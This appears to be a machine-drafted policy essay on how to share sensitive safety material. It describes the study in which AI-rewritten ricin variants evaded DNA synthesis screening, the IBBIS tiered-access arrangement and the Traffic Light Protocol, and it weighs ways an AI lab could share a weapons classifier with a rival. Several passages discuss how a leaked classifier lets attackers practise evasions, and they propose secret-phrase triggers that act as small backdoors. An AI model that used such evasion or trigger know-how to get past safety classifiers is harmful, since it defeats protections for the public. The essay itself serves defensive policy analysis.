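Most large DNA companies screen orders with software that looks for similarity to known dangerous genes. AI design tools weaken this method because they can rewrite a protein's sequence in a way that should preserve its shape, which largely determines what the protein does.

In October 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a scientist at the company, used freely available tools to produce thousands of rewritten versions of the poison ricin on a computer. The researchers recall in a Microsoft Research podcast that two large DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, ran the versions through their screening software, which missed them. According to The Tech (2025), the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council read the researchers' paper at a workshop and advised them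 not to distribute it.

The full study appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025. *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary of the work, reports that the team stress-tested the screening methods with four DNA companies. They started with 72 proteins, 62 of them controlled toxins and ten from viruses. They then used three open-source models to turn these into 76,080 synthetic sequences, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025).

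The team used software to predict each variant's shape, without making any of the proteins. They then scored how reliable each prediction was and how closely the shape matched the original. Variants that scored high on both were the most likely to be dangerous.

Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that the screening tools flagged nearly all the proteins in their original forms but did much worse on the rewritten ones.

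| | Variants the tools flagged |
|---|---|
| Before the fix, one of the weaker tools, all variants | About 23% |
| After the fix, average across tools, all variants | 72% |
| After the fix, average across tools, variants most likely to work | 97% |

The first two figures come from Ticong (2025), *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, and the third from Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. The 97% matters most, because many of the other variants would probably have misfolded and not worked. The first row describes a single tool, so comparing it with the averages exaggerates the improvement.

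The 3% of variants that the screening software misses matter much more if the software leaks. Someone with a private copy could run 1,000 promising variants through it and pick out the 30 or so that it misses. Without a copy, they would have to place real orders with companies that know their customers' names.

It is still unclear how many of the missed variants would work. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) cites laboratory experiments with harmless proteins. These experiments suggest that the design tools tested may not be able to keep a protein functional while changing it enough for patched software to miss it.

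The 2026 paper also reports a test of whether someone could get past the patched software by ordering a gene in pieces. The team cut up 5,505 sequences, most of them rewritten variants. Two of the four tools reliably detected them from pieces only 50 letters long, and newer versions of the other two improved. But the team chose variants that at least three of the four tools had already detected as whole sequences, so the result may not hold for variants that had got through before.

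### How IBBIS controls the data

The main screening companies patched their software within a week or two of learning about the first flaw, but deciding what to publish took at least a year and a half. Some experts wanted the researchers to release everything so that others could check and build on the work, and some wanted them to release very little. Reviewers for *Science* then asked for details that the team had deliberately left out.

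The team gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit based in Geneva. Its technical lead, Tessa Alexanian, described three tiers in the podcast: one contains the rewritten sequences, a more sensitive one adds whether the screening tools caught each sequence, and another contains the code. Knowing which sequences the tools missed would save a poisoner much more work than having the sequences alone, since anyone with enough skill could produce similar ones using public tools.

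The team decided what belonged in these tiers by asking how much each item would add to what a malicious person could already do. This let them publish many details in *Science* that they had left out of a preliminary version in December 2024.

Anyone who wants the restricted material has to tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want it for. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of secrecy. Alexanian expects most people with a recognisable employer and a sensible reason to get access. IBBIS tells rejected applicants why, and they can appeal. It can also release material once the danger has passed. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation will take over. Microsoft provided an endowment to fund this indefinitely.

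A third party makes it easier for a company's rivals to apply, since they don't have to explain their research plans to a competitor. But IBBIS isn't completely independent, because Alexanian is one of the study's authors. IBBIS also can't do much about an approved user who lies, since that person receives everything in the tier after only signing a promise not to share it.

An AI lab could use the same arrangement for a collection of working jailbreaks. But jailbreaks go out of date much faster than the design tools in the DNA study, which were two years old when *Science* published it. A committee that took months to review each request would mostly hand out attacks that no longer worked.

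### Delays, marked copies and labels

The DNA team also delayed public release. In about July 2024, months before the public found out, it told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium about the flaw and the fix together. The consortium has more than 40 members, including fierce competitors.

A delayed release eventually gives every partner the whole method, including dishonest partners. As with export controls, the delay helps only if defenders use the time, as the screening companies did when they installed their patches. A lab that finds an attack on its own classifier could fix the classifier before telling a competitor, but the competitor's customers would be exposed in the meantime. Microsoft accepts a similar risk when it makes some security firms wait for the public patch.

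A sharer can instead hand over the whole method at once and mark each copy to make leaks traceable. Film studios do this with the copies they send to awards voters. In 2004 the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences expelled the actor Carmine Caridi after investigators traced pirated films to tapes marked as his.

A lab could train each partner's copy of its classifier to react oddly to a different set of nonsense phrases that only the lab knows. If a stolen copy turned up, the lab could type in the phrases and see which partner it came from. Twenty phrases, each of which a copy either reacts to or ignores, would be enough to tell more than a million copies apart. Marking takes little work if the lab can add the phrases without retraining the whole classifier, but the lab should check that they don't affect ordinary conversations.

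The marks help only if the lab finds the stolen copy, which it may never do if the thief practises attacks in private. Two recipients could look for the marks by comparing their copies, or retrain the copies until the marks faded. Even a clear mark shows only which copy leaked, not whether an employee sold it or a burglar took it. A secret phrase that changes what a classifier does is also a small backdoor, so a partner that already worries about hidden switches won't like it. Marking doesn't work for an attack that fits in a sentence, because a leaker can reword it.

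Labels are cheaper still. Computer-security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of markings that say how far a message may travel. FIRST, an association of teams that respond to computer attacks, maintains it, and the current version dates from August 2022. *System for classifying sensitive information* and *Traffic Light Protocol* give these meanings:

| Label | Who may see the message |
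|---|---|
| RED | Only the people it was sent to, or those in the room |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| AMBER | The same people, plus clients who need to know |
| GREEN | The recipient's professional community, but not through public channels |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

The first version of FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* requires recipients to get the sender's explicit permission before sharing a message more widely than its label allows. The labels hide nothing from the recipient and, like originator control, depend on the recipient's honesty.

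Senders also have to choose labels carefully. Suppose a lab sends an AMBER warning about a new jailbreak to a firm it hired for red-teaming. The firm's other clients may include rival labs, and the label lets the firm warn them if they need to know. The lab may want that, but if it doesn't, it should use AMBER+STRICT instead.

### Four ways to help the careless competitor

The careless competitor that wants a weapons classifier could receive the classifier file, a hosted version, a test report on its own classifier, or a written design without the settings. The table compares these options using the earlier decision rule. All the numbers are invented, and those for the file are the same as before. Risk compensation, the competitor's starting risk, the harm from a disaster and the downside of helping a rival are the same for every option.

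| What the competitor gets | Chance it adopts the help | Risk removed if it does | Added chance of a leak | Value lost in a leak | Expected benefit | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier file | 50% | 40% | 20% | 10 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Hosted version | 40% | 40% | 5% | 5 | 3.2 | 1.25 |
| Test report | 80% | 15% | 20% | 3 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Written design | 20% | 30% | 20% | 2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

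The file is the most convenient option for the competitor, and also for a thief.

Fewer competitors would accept the hosted version, since it delays every answer and sends their customers' conversations to a rival. But a thief who breaks in probably gets only a password for the service. The lab can cancel the password, as Anthropic did when contractors misused a key to Mythos Preview, though only after a tip from outside. With these numbers, the hosted version is better than the file if the competitor has more than about a 28% chance of adopting it.

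For a test report, the lab attacks the competitor's classifier and lists the attacks that got through. The competitor can check each one by trying it, which it couldn't do with a sanitised intelligence warning. It will probably fix those specific weaknesses, because that is easy and leaving them would be embarrassing, but similar attacks may still work. The lab doesn't share any of its own classifier, but the report reveals how good its testers are and some of the attacks they know. A leak would hurt the competitor most, but it would also hurt the lab a little if the two classifiers share weaknesses.

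The written design does the least damage if it leaks, but it's the only option whose expected harm exceeds its expected benefit. A competitor in a hurry is unlikely to spend months building a classifier from a description. If the competitor had a good safety team and its chance of building the classifier rose to 50%, the expected benefit would be 3.0, and sharing the design would be better than sharing the file.

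The lab can also combine these options. For example, a report showing that the competitor's filter missed 40 requests about nerve agents might persuade its managers to accept the hosted version.

### Would the competitor accept?

A competitor may refuse a classifier it can't inspect. Inspection might not reveal a backdoor, but the competitor can limit the damage from one by keeping its own filter and blocking any conversation that either the filter or the classifier flags. An attacker with a secret phrase that makes the borrowed classifier allow a conversation would still have to get past the competitor's filter. The classifier could still block too much, perhaps on the day of a big product launch, but the competitor would soon notice and switch it off. If the classifier comes as a file, the competitor can also run it on an offline computer.

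This protection disappears if the competitor neglects its own filter because the borrowed one seems sufficient, as a careless company might well do.

Companies that use SecureDNA can't read the list they screen against, but they can inspect the program they run, which is open source. Each check also comes with a signed and dated record showing which version of the list the system used, and a company can show that record to a regulator if something goes wrong. A lab could sign its classifier's verdicts too, although a signature would prove only that the check happened, not that the verdict was right.

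The objection about traffic is harder to answer, because a lab that screens a competitor's conversations learns how many customers the competitor has and what they use its model for. It also sees the customers' medical questions, unpublished research and business plans. Customers and antitrust regulators might object. The lab could promise not to look, but the competitor couldn't check.

The competitor could send only suspicious conversations to the lab's hosted classifier. Suppose the competitor's own lightweight filter flags 1% of traffic, including 90% of the dangerous conversations, and the classifier catches 95% of the dangerous conversations it receives. Together they catch 85.5% of the dangerous conversations, and the lab sees 10,000 of every million conversations. Those 10,000 will include a lot of legitimate but sensitive chemistry and biology work, which the competitor's customers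 may especially want to keep private.

A cloud company that both labs already use could run the classifier instead. The lab would have to trust the company with the classifier and the competitor would have to trust it with the conversations, but both may already trust it with their models.

The classifier could also run in the competitor's own data centre, on chips designed to hide a program's contents from the machine's owner. The conversations would then stay with the competitor and the classifier would stay secret, at least in theory. But researchers with physical access to such chips have repeatedly extracted secrets from them, and the competitor's engineers would have that access at any time.
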